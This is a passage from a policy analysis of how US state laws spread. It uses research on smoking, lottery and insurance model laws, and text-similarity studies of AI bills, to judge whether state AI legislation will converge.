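Much of the large apparent effect of imitation came from learning. When Shipan and Volden put all the mechanisms into one model, the estimate for imitation fell by more than half and the estimate for learning by about a fifth, while the estimates for coercion barely changed. Imitation also faded fastest. The effect of a larger neighbor's rule was about half as large when the rule was two years older, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

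Larger cities learned more from other cities and imitated less than smaller cities did, and competition affected only the smaller ones. Shipan and Volden attribute the difference in learning to larger cities having larger and more capable governments. By analogy, a state legislature with few staff may be more likely to copy a prominent state's AI law than to study how it worked.

Their evidence for learning is indirect. They measured how many people lived under a rule, which shows only that a city had examples to learn from, not whether it learned from them. They argue that this measure is good enough for smoking rules because cities rarely repealed them and later research found that they worked, but nobody can yet say either of AI laws.

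The threat of preemption can also lead lower levels of government to pass rules faster, as happened with smoking. The tobacco industry sought state preemption laws because it was losing in the cities. North Carolina's law gave local governments three months to adopt rules that would survive it, and they passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before. A federal AI law with a similar grace period could set off the same kind of rush in the states.

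### How much text states copy

A state can adopt another state's idea without copying its wording. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) measured copied wording in nearly 400 bills that states passed on 12 policies between 1982 and 2014. The policies included "stand your ground" laws on self-defense and "safe haven" laws, which let parents give up a newborn without prosecution.

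Hansen and colleagues compared the bills by cosine similarity, a technique that plagiarism detectors also use. A program counts how often each word appears in two texts, multiplies the counts word by word, adds up the results and divides by a measure of the texts' lengths. Suppose one text uses "notice" three times and "consumer" four times, and another uses "notice" four times and "consumer" three times. The score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 means the words appear in the same proportions, and 0 means the texts share no words. The researchers multiplied the scores by 100 and kept each law's highest score against any earlier state's law.

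The median score was 65. Indiana's safe haven law scored 71 against the Texas law it partly copied, but it defined the infant's age more loosely and protected the identity of the person leaving the child. Oklahoma's stand your ground law scored 88 against Florida's, but it extended the right to use deadly force to workplaces. Laws with high scores can therefore still differ in important ways. The method would also miss numerical differences between AI laws, because Hansen and colleagues removed numbers before comparing the texts. Two otherwise identical chatbot laws that required a reminder "every 2 hours" and "every 3 hours" would score 100.

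Legislatures with fewer resources copied more. Other things being equal, California, whose legislature has the most resources, scored about 21 points lower on copying than New Hampshire, whose legislature has the fewest. With a second index of resources, the gap was about 14 points. Spending on staff seemed to matter most, but that result was no longer statistically significant in a check that relaxed some of the model's assumptions.

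Copying is risky for a legislature that lacks the staff to review what it borrows. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill.

When an interest group had written a model text for a policy, similarity scores were about nine points higher, a modest gain, and states were more likely to adopt the policy. The nine-point gain may overstate the effect of the texts, since groups have good reason to write them for ideas that are already popular. Hansen and colleagues found that later adopters copied more than earlier ones, and they interpret this as states settling on a common approach. Part of that pattern may be an artifact of how copying is measured. A late adopter's law is compared with more earlier laws, so its highest score will tend to be higher even if it copied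 no more than others did.

These results make the three frontier laws look unusual. California, New York and Illinois have well-resourced legislatures, the kind that rewrite borrowed bills most, yet MultiState describes their laws as nearly identical. That similarity fits the CSIS account, in which the same industry objections shaped the bills in each state, better than the idea that legislatures copied one another in a hurry.

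### Why most studies overstate spread

Nearly all of this research is about policies that many states adopted, because a law that only one state passed gives researchers little to analyze. Hansen and colleagues, citing Andrew Karch and co-authors, call this a "pro-innovation" bias and admit that their own 12 policies are not a representative sample. They chose policies that varied in how fast and how widely they spread, but all 12 did spread.

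A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Ten new ideas have each just been adopted by one state. Among the other 49 states, four of the ideas have a yearly adoption rate of 10%, and six have a rate of 1%. After five years, the first four have each spread to about 20 more states, and the other six to only two or three each. A researcher who studies only the successful four will report a rate of 10%, but the average rate across all ten is 4.6%, and the average idea has spread to fewer than ten more states.

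The standard methods can add to the problem. Event history analysis begins tracking a policy when the first state adopts it, so it leaves out bills that no state passed. Boehmke and Skinner's adoption rate also drops a policy after its last recorded adoption. If a dozen states pass a law in five years and no state passes it in the next ten, the rate excludes those ten years.

Walker's 1969 article is a partial exception. Baumgartner writes that scholars often cite it as proof that policies spread quickly, but that Walker was just as interested in the policies that didn't and in states that were proud to be laggards.

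The same bias can affect arguments about AI laws. A case for convergence based on the three frontier laws should also include the bills modeled on Colorado's 2024 law, most of which failed. A fair estimate of the adoption rate for AI laws would include every kind of law that at least one state has passed, whether or not other states followed.

### When a subject becomes partisan

Lotteries made a convenient test case partly because neither party had a settled position on them. Liberals liked the money for public services but disliked taking it from poorer players, while conservatives liked avoiding a tax increase but disliked promoting gambling. Berry and Berry therefore left the governing party out of their model.

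AI began in a similar way. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). About 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. These numbers are rough because only about 2% of the legislators who got the survey answered it.

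Jacobson and colleagues also studied four cases of AI regulation that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. The sponsor removed this requirement but kept one that the software be open to public inspection, and the Republican-led legislature passed the bill unanimously. Illinois's 2019 law on AI analysis of job interviews required notice and consent and passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that added a requirement for employers to report applicants' race.

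In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes, even though it paused purchases of the technology by police and schools. Jacobson and colleagues point out that academics testified in favor of the second bill, while insurers fought civil rights and consumer groups over the first. They conclude that the parties divide over AI when legislators connect it to an existing partisan dispute, such as racial discrimination, or propose heavier regulation.

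Four enacted laws are a small sample, and looking only at enacted laws repeats the selection problem. Still, the pattern suggests that different kinds of AI law will spread in very different ways. Transparency rules may cross party lines while rules on discrimination stay within one party.

Partisanship probably affects these mechanisms too. Hansen and colleagues found that states were less likely to adopt a policy the further their governments were ideologically from that of the first state to pass it. A law passed in California may therefore help similar bills in Illinois and hurt them in Texas. Learning should also weaken if legislators discount evidence from states run by the other party. Partisanship should affect coercion least, because a state can lose highway money whichever party governs.

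For a forecast, the most important effect is on the number of states that might ever adopt a law. Boehmke and Skinner call states that would never adopt a given policy "immune". They regard such cases as rare, but a partisan subject could make them common. The formula then needs a limit. If only a share *s* of the states is open to the law, the expected share that has adopted it after *t* years is

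*s* × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*)

In one hypothetical case, every state is open to a law, and 8.9% of the states without it adopt it each year. In another, only half the states are open to the law, but 20% of the open states without it adopt it each year.

| Years after the start | Share adopted if every state is open to the law | Share adopted if half the states are |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24% | 24% |
| 10 | 61% | 45% |
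| 20 | 85% | 49% |

After three years, the total number of adoptions is the same in both cases, and most AI laws are not much older than that. The adoption rate gives an early hint. If half the states are closed to the idea, the share of states without the law that adopt it each year falls from 10% in the first year to less than 7% in the fourth. But with only a few adoptions a year, a drop of that size could easily be chance. Which states adopt the law is a better clue. Three adoptions by Democratic-led states fit both cases about equally well, but adoptions under both parties, such as the 2026 laws on companion chatbots, are much harder to explain if half the states are closed to the idea.

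## How much AI bills copy each other

States have copied each other's lottery and smoking laws, but that doesn't show how much they copy each other on AI. Researchers have begun to measure this by comparing the wording of AI bills, studying which states pass AI laws and tracing which states cite each other. They find that states often take up the same subjects, but their bills seldom share much text.

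### Three model texts and 1,804 bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), from the ACLU and Brown University, is the most direct test of copying. It searched 1,564 state bills and 240 federal ones, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, for wording from three model bills. Workday, which sells human-resources software to large employers, wrote one on automated tools for decisions such as hiring. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, wrote the Online Civil Rights Act, and ALEC, a group of conservative legislators and companies, wrote the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act.

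The search had four steps:

1. Split every bill and every model into sentences, and ignore sentences shorter than ten words.
2. Score each model sentence against the bill's sentences by counting the characters a program must insert or delete to turn one into the other.
3. Count a model sentence as matched if it scores at least 80%.
4. Call a bill "highly similar" to the model if at least ten of the model's sentences match.

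In its simplest form, the score is

1 − (insertions + deletions) ÷ (combined length of the two sentences)

If a bill copies a 100-character sentence but swaps one ten-letter word for another with no letters in common, that takes ten deletions and ten insertions, so the score is 1 − 20 ÷ 200, or 90%. The researchers used a variant that compares the shorter sentence with whichever part of the longer one matches it best. A bill can therefore copy a sentence, add an exception at the end and still score 100%.

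| Model text | When it became public | Matches in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | December 2023 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | March 2024, through the press | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
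| ALEC | Finalized August 2024 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The 25 matches amount to 1.4% of the bills, or slightly less if any bill matched two models. That share understates copying, because most of the bills had no reason to borrow from these texts. For example, about 30% dealt with task forces. If every match were among the 319 bills that the researchers grouped under consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems, the share within that group would be about 8%. The researchers also cut the 245 longest bills down to the passages around AI keywords, keeping 23% of the words on average, which may have hidden some matches.

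Similar wording does not show who copied whom. Four of the Lawyers' Committee matches are bills from 2023, though the committee released its text only in December of that year. The researchers used each bill's latest version, so sponsors may have amended some of those bills later, but the committee may also have borrowed from existing bills. Two 2024 bills match ALEC's text, which ALEC finished in August 2024, when most legislatures had adjourned for the year. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the three 2023 bills matching Workday's model drew on it or helped to shape it.

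The AI Civil Rights Act is a clear case of copying. A senator introduced it in Congress in September 2024 with the Lawyers' Committee's endorsement. It follows the committee's model bill almost sentence by sentence but leaves out the section on data security.

### How Workday's text traveled

Workday's model is the best documented of the three because a journalist obtained a confidential draft. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* found similar language in bills from six states. A Workday lobbyist told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. In March 2024, another Workday executive addressed a multistate working group of legislators convened by Connecticut state senator James Maroney. Maroney had sponsored a Connecticut privacy law that many other states later copied, partly through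 the same group. He told The Record that he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model.

Washington representative Clyde Shavers worked on his bill with Workday and other technology companies, and also spoke to a California legislator who had a similar bill. Illinois has the most matches with Workday's text, although the company said it had not lobbied on AI there. Text can evidently reach a state without its author's help, but the Illinois case doesn't show whether it came through legislators, other companies or a public bill database.

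A clause in Workday's text limits the rules to tools that are "the controlling factor" in a decision. Bills in at least six states contained the clause with small changes. Critics told The Record that few companies would admit to using software that way, so most would escape the law. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses its output.

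The number of bills matching Workday's model fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and organized opposition may have contributed. The opposition has continued, and model legislation on AI at work from the Communications Workers of America (CWA 2026), a union, lists the "Workday Bills" as bad legislation to be aware of.

But the drop is only four bills, and the 2025 count stops in mid-April. Sponsors in other states may also have switched to using Colorado's 2024 law, which had already passed, as their template. This search would count bills modeled on that law only if they also matched one of the three models.

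The hiring laws passed since then leave out the main duty in Workday's model, which was for companies to assess the impact of their own tools. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* describes new laws in Colorado and Connecticut that rely on disclosure and require neither risk assessments nor bias audits.

### Most repetition happens inside one state

*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim's 2025 dissertation, compares more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 with each other instead of with a few models. Much of the similarity came from legislators reintroducing their own state's bills in later sessions or filing near-duplicates in the same session. Bills in different states sometimes used similar language at about the same time, but states seldom reused text from another state's earlier session. Kim concludes that similar text often reflects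 legislative routine and a wish to signal concern, not the spread of a policy from state to state.

*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper for an April 2026 conference that appears to draw on the same research, adds that the rare copying between states occurs mostly in definitions.

These findings make the ACLU and Brown counts harder to interpret, because where stalled bills do not carry over, each reintroduced version counts as another bill. The three Illinois bills that match Workday's model could be three versions of one proposal.

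Shared definitions still matter because they decide which systems and companies a law covers, as Workday's "controlling factor" clause did. When two states define a regulated tool identically, companies face one less source of conflict, even if everything else in the states' laws differs.

### What text matching misses

Text matching can miss real copying. One bill might read, "An employer must tell applicants when software ranks them," and another, "No person may use an automated tool to order candidates without giving prior notice." The duties are nearly the same, but the sentences would almost certainly fail an 80% test. The ten-sentence threshold also misses short, important borrowings. According to The Record, key language in Connecticut's 2024 bill matched Workday's model nearly word for word, but Pham and colleagues found too few matching sentences to count it.

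Text matching can also exaggerate agreement. If a bill copies a 100-character sentence but changes "shall" to "may", the similarity score is still about 97%, even though the change turns a duty into an option.

The sample also ends in April 2025, before California, New York and Illinois passed the frontier laws that Dunne describes as an apparently coordinated set, and before the chatbot laws of 2026. Copying rates may have been low in 2023 and 2024 partly because there were few AI laws to copy.

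### Which states pass AI laws

If states learn from their neighbors or allies, laws should spread between those states even when the wording changes. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) tested for this pattern in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, using event history analysis, the method Berry and Berry used to study lotteries. Of the 181 AI bills in their data from 2018 to 2022, states enacted 27.

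The study found that adoption by a neighboring state, or by one with similar politics, had no significant effect on whether a state passed an AI law. States were less likely to pass one when unemployment or inflation was higher. The study found weak evidence that states with large economies, or with Democratic control of the whole state government, were more likely to pass one.

Parinandi and colleagues found no neighbor effect, which conflicts with the preliminary UC Davis finding that states were more likely to act once their neighbors had. The UC Davis sample is larger and more recent, so it probably deserves more weight. Parinandi and colleagues had at most 27 laws to explain with 15 variables, so they could easily have missed a real effect. They also counted any AI law as an adoption, so a state that set up a study committee could count as following a neighbor that restricted facial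 recognition. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the label "AI legislation" covers subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems. The inflation result is also fragile, because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the finding rests on a handful of yearly figures.

Individual legislators' votes show a clearer pattern. Democrats had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting for an AI consumer protection bill, and Republicans had an 84% chance. The parties did not differ consistently on other AI bills, most of which were about economic development. These figures cover only bills that reached a recorded vote, which usually pass, so the parties probably disagreed more over bills that never got that far.

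Party also affects who introduces bills. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, a Brookings analysis of 385 bills from the 2025 sessions, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of state traits that go with high or low activity. Younger states that lean Democratic and richer states with Democratic governors introduced the most bills, and six states, including California, New York and Illinois, fit both descriptions. The researchers expect AI laws to spread unevenly because some states lack the money and staff to act and others object on principle. Because they compared states' traits, their analysis cannot show whether one state's bill led to another's.

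Introducing bills is also different from passing them, since most of the AI laws that Winters and Weiland counted for 2025 came from states that Donald Trump won. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a follow-up by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), found that states had passed 38.6% of bills on responsible governance, which are largely about rules and institutions for the government itself. They had passed 15.5% of bills on transparency, the largest category, and bills to protect individuals had the lowest pass rate. Bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states. These rates date from October 2025, when most of the bills were still pending, so they will change.

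A forecast based on introduced bills would therefore overestimate how far rules for companies will spread and put too much weight on the states that introduce the most bills. State AI committees may be a better early sign. Migineishvili and colleagues cite research that found that states with committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. They also report that 18 of the 31 states with a committee have published its findings. But a state that already wants to regulate AI is also more likely to set up a committee.

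### Self-driving cars, twelve years on

Most AI laws are too new to show how they will develop, but laws on self-driving cars are older. Nevada passed the first in 2011. *The Future of AI Is in the States*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, charts what states had enacted by 2023 in six areas: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing and registration, operators, testing, and data privacy.

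Their chart shows that 40 states had acted in at least one of six areas. Only California had acted in all six, and 12 states had acted in just one. Eighteen had authorized testing on public roads, and five had addressed the privacy of the data that vehicles collect. The rules also differed within each area. Georgia does not require a person in a self-driving vehicle to have a driver's license while the system is engaged, but New York and North Carolina require test operators to have one.

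If Nevada's law marks the start, these totals imply that about 12% of the remaining states acted on self-driving cars each year, but only about 3.5% a year authorized testing. States converged on the subject much faster than on any particular rule. The 12% may be too high, because some entries have little to do with self-driving cars, such as a Connecticut provision that lets officials enter private property to restore rail service.

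Self-driving car laws are an imperfect guide to AI laws in general, because the subject did spread among states and because it involves licensing and insurance, which states have long regulated in their own ways. But in twelve years without a general federal statute, states did not arrive at a common text.

### Guidance on AI in schools

Copying is far more common in policies that don't require legislation. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers the nonbinding guidance on AI in schools that education departments in 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued.

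Of the 36 jurisdictions, 28 cite TeachAI, an initiative the nonprofit Code.org helped launch. Wyoming uses TeachAI's template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. The researchers also compared the documents with TeachAI's text and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. These phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words contains 91 of them.

The departments cite each other too, though usually without borrowing anything. Memon and colleagues counted 61 citations from one state to another. Only eight were explicit adoptions, in which a state took something specific, such as Washington's model for student use of AI, and acknowledged it. Most citations went to a few early publishers, mainly Oregon, Washington and North Carolina. Going early was not enough to attract them, since California published second and only four states cite it. (Memon helped to write Washington's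 guidance.)

Neighboring states were no more alike than distant ones in the sources they cited, and the topics covered had almost no relation to a state's politics or resources. Nearly every document discusses data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias. Part of that agreement comes from federal law. Twenty-nine of the 36 documents cite the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the main federal statute protecting student records. States can look as if they are copying each other when they are responding to the same federal rule or outside template.

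### Data that would settle the question

A better test would start with enacted laws and drop duplicates. MultiState's 145 laws from 2025 make 10,440 possible pairs, few enough for a program to compare in full. Laws on the same subject share some phrases even without copying, so researchers would need a baseline, such as the overlap between laws drafted too close together in time for one to have copied the other.

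They would also need to compare meaning. Memon and colleagues used sentence embeddings, which turn sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when their meanings are similar, but counted only near-identical sentences. A lower threshold would catch restated ideas but also more false matches, so lawyers would have to check the results. Someone would still have to record what each law requires, who must comply, the size threshold and the penalty, much as Mallinson and colleagues did in outline for self-driving cars.

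To measure how fast laws spread, researchers also need to include the laws that no other state followed. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) provides a starting point. It identifies 3,124 AI bills among about 1.45 million state bills and sorts them by purpose. About 62% would regulate AI, and one in four would only order a study, a report or a task force. Removing that last group would keep researchers from mistaking the spread of study committees for the spread of regulation.

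The history of a bill's text before it becomes public is the hardest data to get. Early drafts, lobbying records and the dates when sponsors received a model bill would show who copied whom, but Workday's draft was marked confidential and became public only through a leak.

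## What the insurance regulators' model laws show

Researchers who study AI bills often have to guess who wrote a text and which legislators received it. Insurance model laws are better documented. The NAIC publishes them with their dates, and at its national meetings it reports how many jurisdictions have adopted each recent one, including models that no jurisdiction has adopted. States face a penalty for ignoring some of these models but not others.

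Insurance is also a close legal parallel to AI. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that insurance was interstate commerce, which exposed it to federal regulation. Congress responded with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves insurance to the states unless a federal statute deals with it specifically. An insurer that sells nationwide therefore answers to a separate regulator in each state. Those regulators have worked through the NAIC since 1871. Insurance Journal's *NAIC Says 2026 Priorities Include Disaster Preparedness, Responsible Tech Use* (2026) lists 56 members, covering the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The NAIC counts adoptions by jurisdiction, so 28 adoptions are half of the possible total.

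### From draft to statute

The NAIC tightened its process in 2007. Until then a simple majority of members could approve a model law, and approved models often went nowhere in the legislatures, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Considers What a Vote Really Means* (2008). The NAIC (2023) describes the current process, which works roughly as follows:

1. A group of regulators proposes a model. The subject must call for a national minimum standard or uniform rules, and the NAIC must commit substantial staff time to getting the model adopted.
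2. The group's parent committee and the NAIC's Executive Committee approve the request.
3. State regulators write the text with help from NAIC staff, and take comments from insurers and consumer groups in public meetings. They have one year plus one national meeting to finish.
4. Two-thirds of the parent committee and then two-thirds of the full membership must vote for the draft.
5. Commissioners take the model home. The NAIC's goal is for a majority of states to adopt it within three years, with as few changes as possible.

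If a subject fails the test in step 1, the group can still write a guideline, which a state may use as the basis for a law, regulation or bulletin.

Most models that stall do so at the last step, adoption by the states. At a 2008 meeting, commissioners discovered they disagreed about what a yes vote committed them to. The NAIC now says that a commissioner who votes yes promises resources to implement the model at home, but no commissioner can promise that a legislature will pass it. The NAIC's March count (NAIC 2026) includes nine new models or sets of amendments that were at least three years old. Only three of them had been adopted by more than half of the 56 jurisdictions, and two of those three were accreditation requirements.

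### How accreditation adds pressure

The NAIC's accreditation program grew out of the insolvencies of several large insurers in the mid-to-late 1980s. A congressional inquiry into the failures began in May 1988. The NAIC started designing the program that September and adopted its first standards in June 1989, according to its *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026). The states were partly defending their own authority, since the congressional report had criticized state regulation.

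The NAIC's accreditation program certifies state insurance departments. A review team spends several days at each department every five years, and NAIC staff check for changes in the other years. The team looks at how the department examines companies and trains its staff, and NAIC lawyers review the state's statutes against a list of 22 standards for ordinary insurers. For some subjects, such as the capital an insurer must hold, the state needs the NAIC's model or something "substantially similar". For others, such as the supervision of managing agents, it needs only a regulatory framework along the lines of the model. If a department doesn't meet the standards, a committee of regulators can put it on probation, or suspend or revoke its accreditation.

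Accreditation matters to a state because other states can accept an accredited department's report on an insurer's finances instead of sending their own examiners. If the department loses its accreditation, insurers based in that state may face repeated examinations by other states. Those insurers then have a reason to lobby their own legislature to adopt the NAIC's text.

A large state can hold out for years, as New York's insurance department operated without NAIC accreditation for nearly two decades before earning it in 2009, according to PropertyCasualty360's *N.Y. Insurance Department Finally Gets NAIC Accreditation* (2009). But by January 2026, every state was accredited, along with the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

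Adding a model to the standards normally takes at least four years, which is longer than most state AI laws have existed. The NAIC gives interested parties a year to evaluate the proposal, requires 60% votes in committee and in the full membership, and then gives states two years to comply. Sponsors must also explain how the proposal relates directly to monitoring insurers' solvency. That would probably be hard to do for a rule against AI systems that discriminate among applicants, even if many regulators supported it.

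Sponsors also have to report how many jurisdictions have already adopted the proposal. The committee can therefore favor models that are spreading anyway, so high adoption of a required model is partly a result of how the committee selects models.

### Two amendments to the same law

The best evidence that accreditation itself matters comes from two sets of amendments to the Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act, a model law that lets regulators supervise the corporate groups that insurers belong to. In late 2020 the NAIC added a calculation of the whole group's capital and a stress test of whether large life insurers could raise enough cash in a crisis. In the summer of 2021 it added provisions on receivership, in which a regulator takes over a failed insurer. NAIC's *New or Revised Financial Solvency Regulation-Related Model Laws and Regulations* (2026) shows that accreditation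 has required the 2020 changes since January 1, 2026, but allows and does not require the 2021 changes.

By March 2026, 49 jurisdictions had adopted the required changes and 28 had adopted the optional ones. The required changes had a head start of about eight months, which is too short to explain the gap of 21 jurisdictions. The optional changes gained only two more jurisdictions between March and July, according to NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026).

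The comparison is imperfect. The regulators made the 2020 changes mandatory because they thought them more important, and legislators may have adopted them for the same reason. A US agreement with the European Union gave states that host international insurers another reason to adopt a group capital test.

The gap nearly disappears in the companion model regulations, which contain the detailed forms and instructions for each set of amendments. In March, 32 jurisdictions had adopted the required companion and 29 the optional one. The accreditation standards let a state comply through a statute, a regulation, an administrative practice or a mix of these, which probably explains why so many adopted only the statute.

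### Federal deadlines

The federal government can put more pressure on states than the NAIC can. Insurers buy coverage from reinsurers, and states used to require foreign reinsurers to post collateral in the United States before an insurer could take full credit for the coverage on its balance sheet. The United States agreed with the European Union in 2017, and with the United Kingdom in 2018, to end this requirement for qualifying companies. From September 2022, the federal government could preempt state rules that still conflicted with the agreements.

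The NAIC amended its credit for reinsurance models in June 2019. Mayer Brown's *States Continue Adoption of Amended Credit for Reinsurance Models* (2022) reports that by early January 2022, 46 jurisdictions had enacted the changes to the model law, and 26 of them had also adopted the regulation. Adoption over those two and a half years was faster than for the NAIC's other recent models. Accreditation requires the credit for reinsurance model too, so the states faced both kinds of pressure, and we can't tell from the count how much each contributed.

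Congress had used a similar threat two decades earlier. Insurance agents and brokers had to qualify separately in each state where they sold. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 gave the states three years to fix this. If a majority did not make their licensing laws uniform or reciprocal, a new national body would license agents and brokers across state lines. The NAIC wrote a model licensing act in 2000, and enough states qualified in time to keep the national body from forming. But they qualified through reciprocity, by honoring each other's licenses, which did not require identical rules. Differences persisted, and in 2015 Congress authorized a national body anyway.

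The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered a reward instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission had tried to regulate indexed annuities, retirement products whose returns follow a stock index, as securities. Dodd-Frank exempts them from that treatment if a state's sales rules are at least as strong as the NAIC's model on annuity suitability, which requires sellers to have grounds for believing that a product suits the buyer. An insurer can also qualify for the exemption by following the model's standards nationwide, so insurers' practices can converge even where state laws do not. The NAIC strengthened this model in 2020 and was still campaigning for wider adoption two years later, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2022).

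Vaguer threats of federal action have had much less effect. In the summer of 2004 the NAIC and an association of insurance legislators jointly adopted a model law on market conduct, meaning how insurers treat their customers. Congress was then considering a draft bill to make state insurance regulation more uniform, and the model was one of several efforts to show Congress that federal direction was unnecessary, Insurance Journal (2004) reported. But no state had adopted the model by the end of 2005. Insurers complained that it did not meet their concerns, and the legislators' association agreed to reconsider it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NCOIL Rethinking Market Conduct Model* (2005).

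### A model without a penalty

The Insurance Data Security Model Law of 2017 is the longest-running recent test of whether states will adopt a model law with weak backing. The NAIC wrote it after large data breaches at insurers and other institutions. It requires insurers, agents and others with an insurance license to maintain a security program, investigate breaches and notify the state's commissioner.

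The US Treasury urged states to adopt the model promptly. According to an early NAIC brief, the Treasury also recommended that Congress set uniform rules itself if the states had not done so within five years. This resembled the reinsurance deadline, except that nothing would happen automatically, because Congress would still have to pass a law.

The brief listed four adopting states: Michigan, Mississippi, Ohio and South Carolina. PropertyCasualty360's *Navigating the maze of state cybersecurity regulations* (2021) counted 18 by October 2021, including seven that had acted that year, perhaps partly because the deadline was approaching. Adopters included states as politically different as Connecticut and Mississippi, but none of the four most populous states, California, Texas, Florida and New York. *Understanding the NAIC Insurance Data Security Model Law* (2022), a guide from the privacy-software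 company RadarFirst, put the count at 21 around mid-2022. The five years ended without uniform state rules, and Congress did not impose any. The count reached 28 in March 2026 and had not changed by July.

These counts become easier to compare as yearly adoption rates. The formula from the lottery example, rearranged, gives the yearly rate *h* from the share *s* of jurisdictions that adopted a model within *t* years:

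*h* = 1 − (1 − *s*)^(1/*t*)

For example, 16 of 56 jurisdictions, or 28.6%, adopted the pet insurance model in about 3.6 years. The annual rate is therefore 1 − 0.714^(1/3.6), or about 9%. The table gives rates as of January 2022 for the reinsurance changes and as of March 2026 for the others. It leaves out companion regulations and models less than two years old.

| Model or amendments | Year | Pressure on states | Jurisdictions | Yearly rate |
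|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for reinsurance | 2019 | Federal preemption and accreditation | 46 | 50% |
| Group capital and stress tests | 2020 | Accreditation | 49 | 33% |
| Receivership | 2021 | Optional for accreditation | 28 | 14% |
| Pet insurance | 2022 | None | 16 | 9% |
| Data security | 2017 | Treasury recommendation | 28 | 8% |
| Property and casualty guaranty funds | 2023 | Optional for accreditation | 10 | 8% |
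| Rebates to customers | 2021 | None | 16 | 7% |
| Participating income annuities | 2021 | None | 5 | 2% |
| Insurance placed by mortgage lenders | 2021 | None | 3 | 1% |
| Mortgage guaranty insurance | 2023 | None | 0 | 0% |

The eight models without a binding requirement have a median adoption rate between 7% and 8% a year. At 7.5% a year, about a third of jurisdictions would have adopted a model after five years. At 33% a year, the rate for the group capital changes, 86% would have. The table includes models that failed to spread, so it avoids much of the pro-innovation bias.

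As with lotteries, the adoption rate changed over time. In 2021, seven of the 45 jurisdictions that still lacked the data security model adopted it, or about 16%. From mid-2022 to March 2026, the rate averaged about 6%. Low rates may also reflect a lack of need, since a state with no mortgage guaranty insurers has little reason to update its rules for them.

*The market for model laws* (Alexander, Grace and Luo, 2024), a longer study funded by the NAIC, examined the spread of 197 NAIC models and reached similar conclusions. States were more likely to adopt a model if it was required for accreditation, simple, different from existing state law or recently amended by the NAIC. The study found no significant effect for various traits of the states themselves.

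The research also found that states followed their geographic and ideological neighbors, even though insurance is a technical field and every state receives the same text from the same association. This supports the preliminary UC Davis finding that neighbors influence AI laws. It also makes regional or partisan blocs more plausible for AI, where the parties have more to disagree about than in insurance.

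### How far states changed the texts

Adoption counts overstate how much state laws have in common. The NAIC's map for its data security model, *Implementation of Model Act #668* (2026), warns that a state marked as having acted may not have adopted every element of the model.

The state laws differed partly in their deadlines. A chart from the law firm Faegre Drinker shows that Alabama, Delaware, Hawaii, Iowa and Louisiana each gave companies one year from the date its law took effect to set up a security program, and two years to bring outside service providers into it. Alabama's first deadline fell in May 2020, and Iowa's last one in January 2024. Indiana's law took effect in June 2021 and required a security program the same day.

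Differences in deadlines stop mattering once the last deadline has passed. A national insurer probably built one program for all states in time for the earliest deadline, so insurers' practices may have converged before state laws did.

States departed much further from the NAIC's text on rebates. Most states have long barred insurers and agents from offering customers gifts or discounts not mentioned in the policy. These laws date from the late nineteenth century, when regulators feared that rebates would weaken insurers and favor some customers over others. Technology companies later began offering services that help customers avoid losses, and state officials disagreed about whether these were illegal rebates. In 2021 the NAIC revised its model to set common terms.

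*Modernizing Anti-Rebate Laws* (Parson, Marlett and colleagues, 2025) draws on questionnaires sent to insurance departments, interviews with regulators and trade associations, and a reading of the statutes. Roughly half of the states had adopted the model law's changes or aligned their rules with them, but states differed considerably over the dollar value of permitted gifts, non-cash benefits and whether the rules covered business insurance. Some fully accommodated the new technology, while others resisted, citing the difficulty of enforcement, politics or the risk of disrupting the market.

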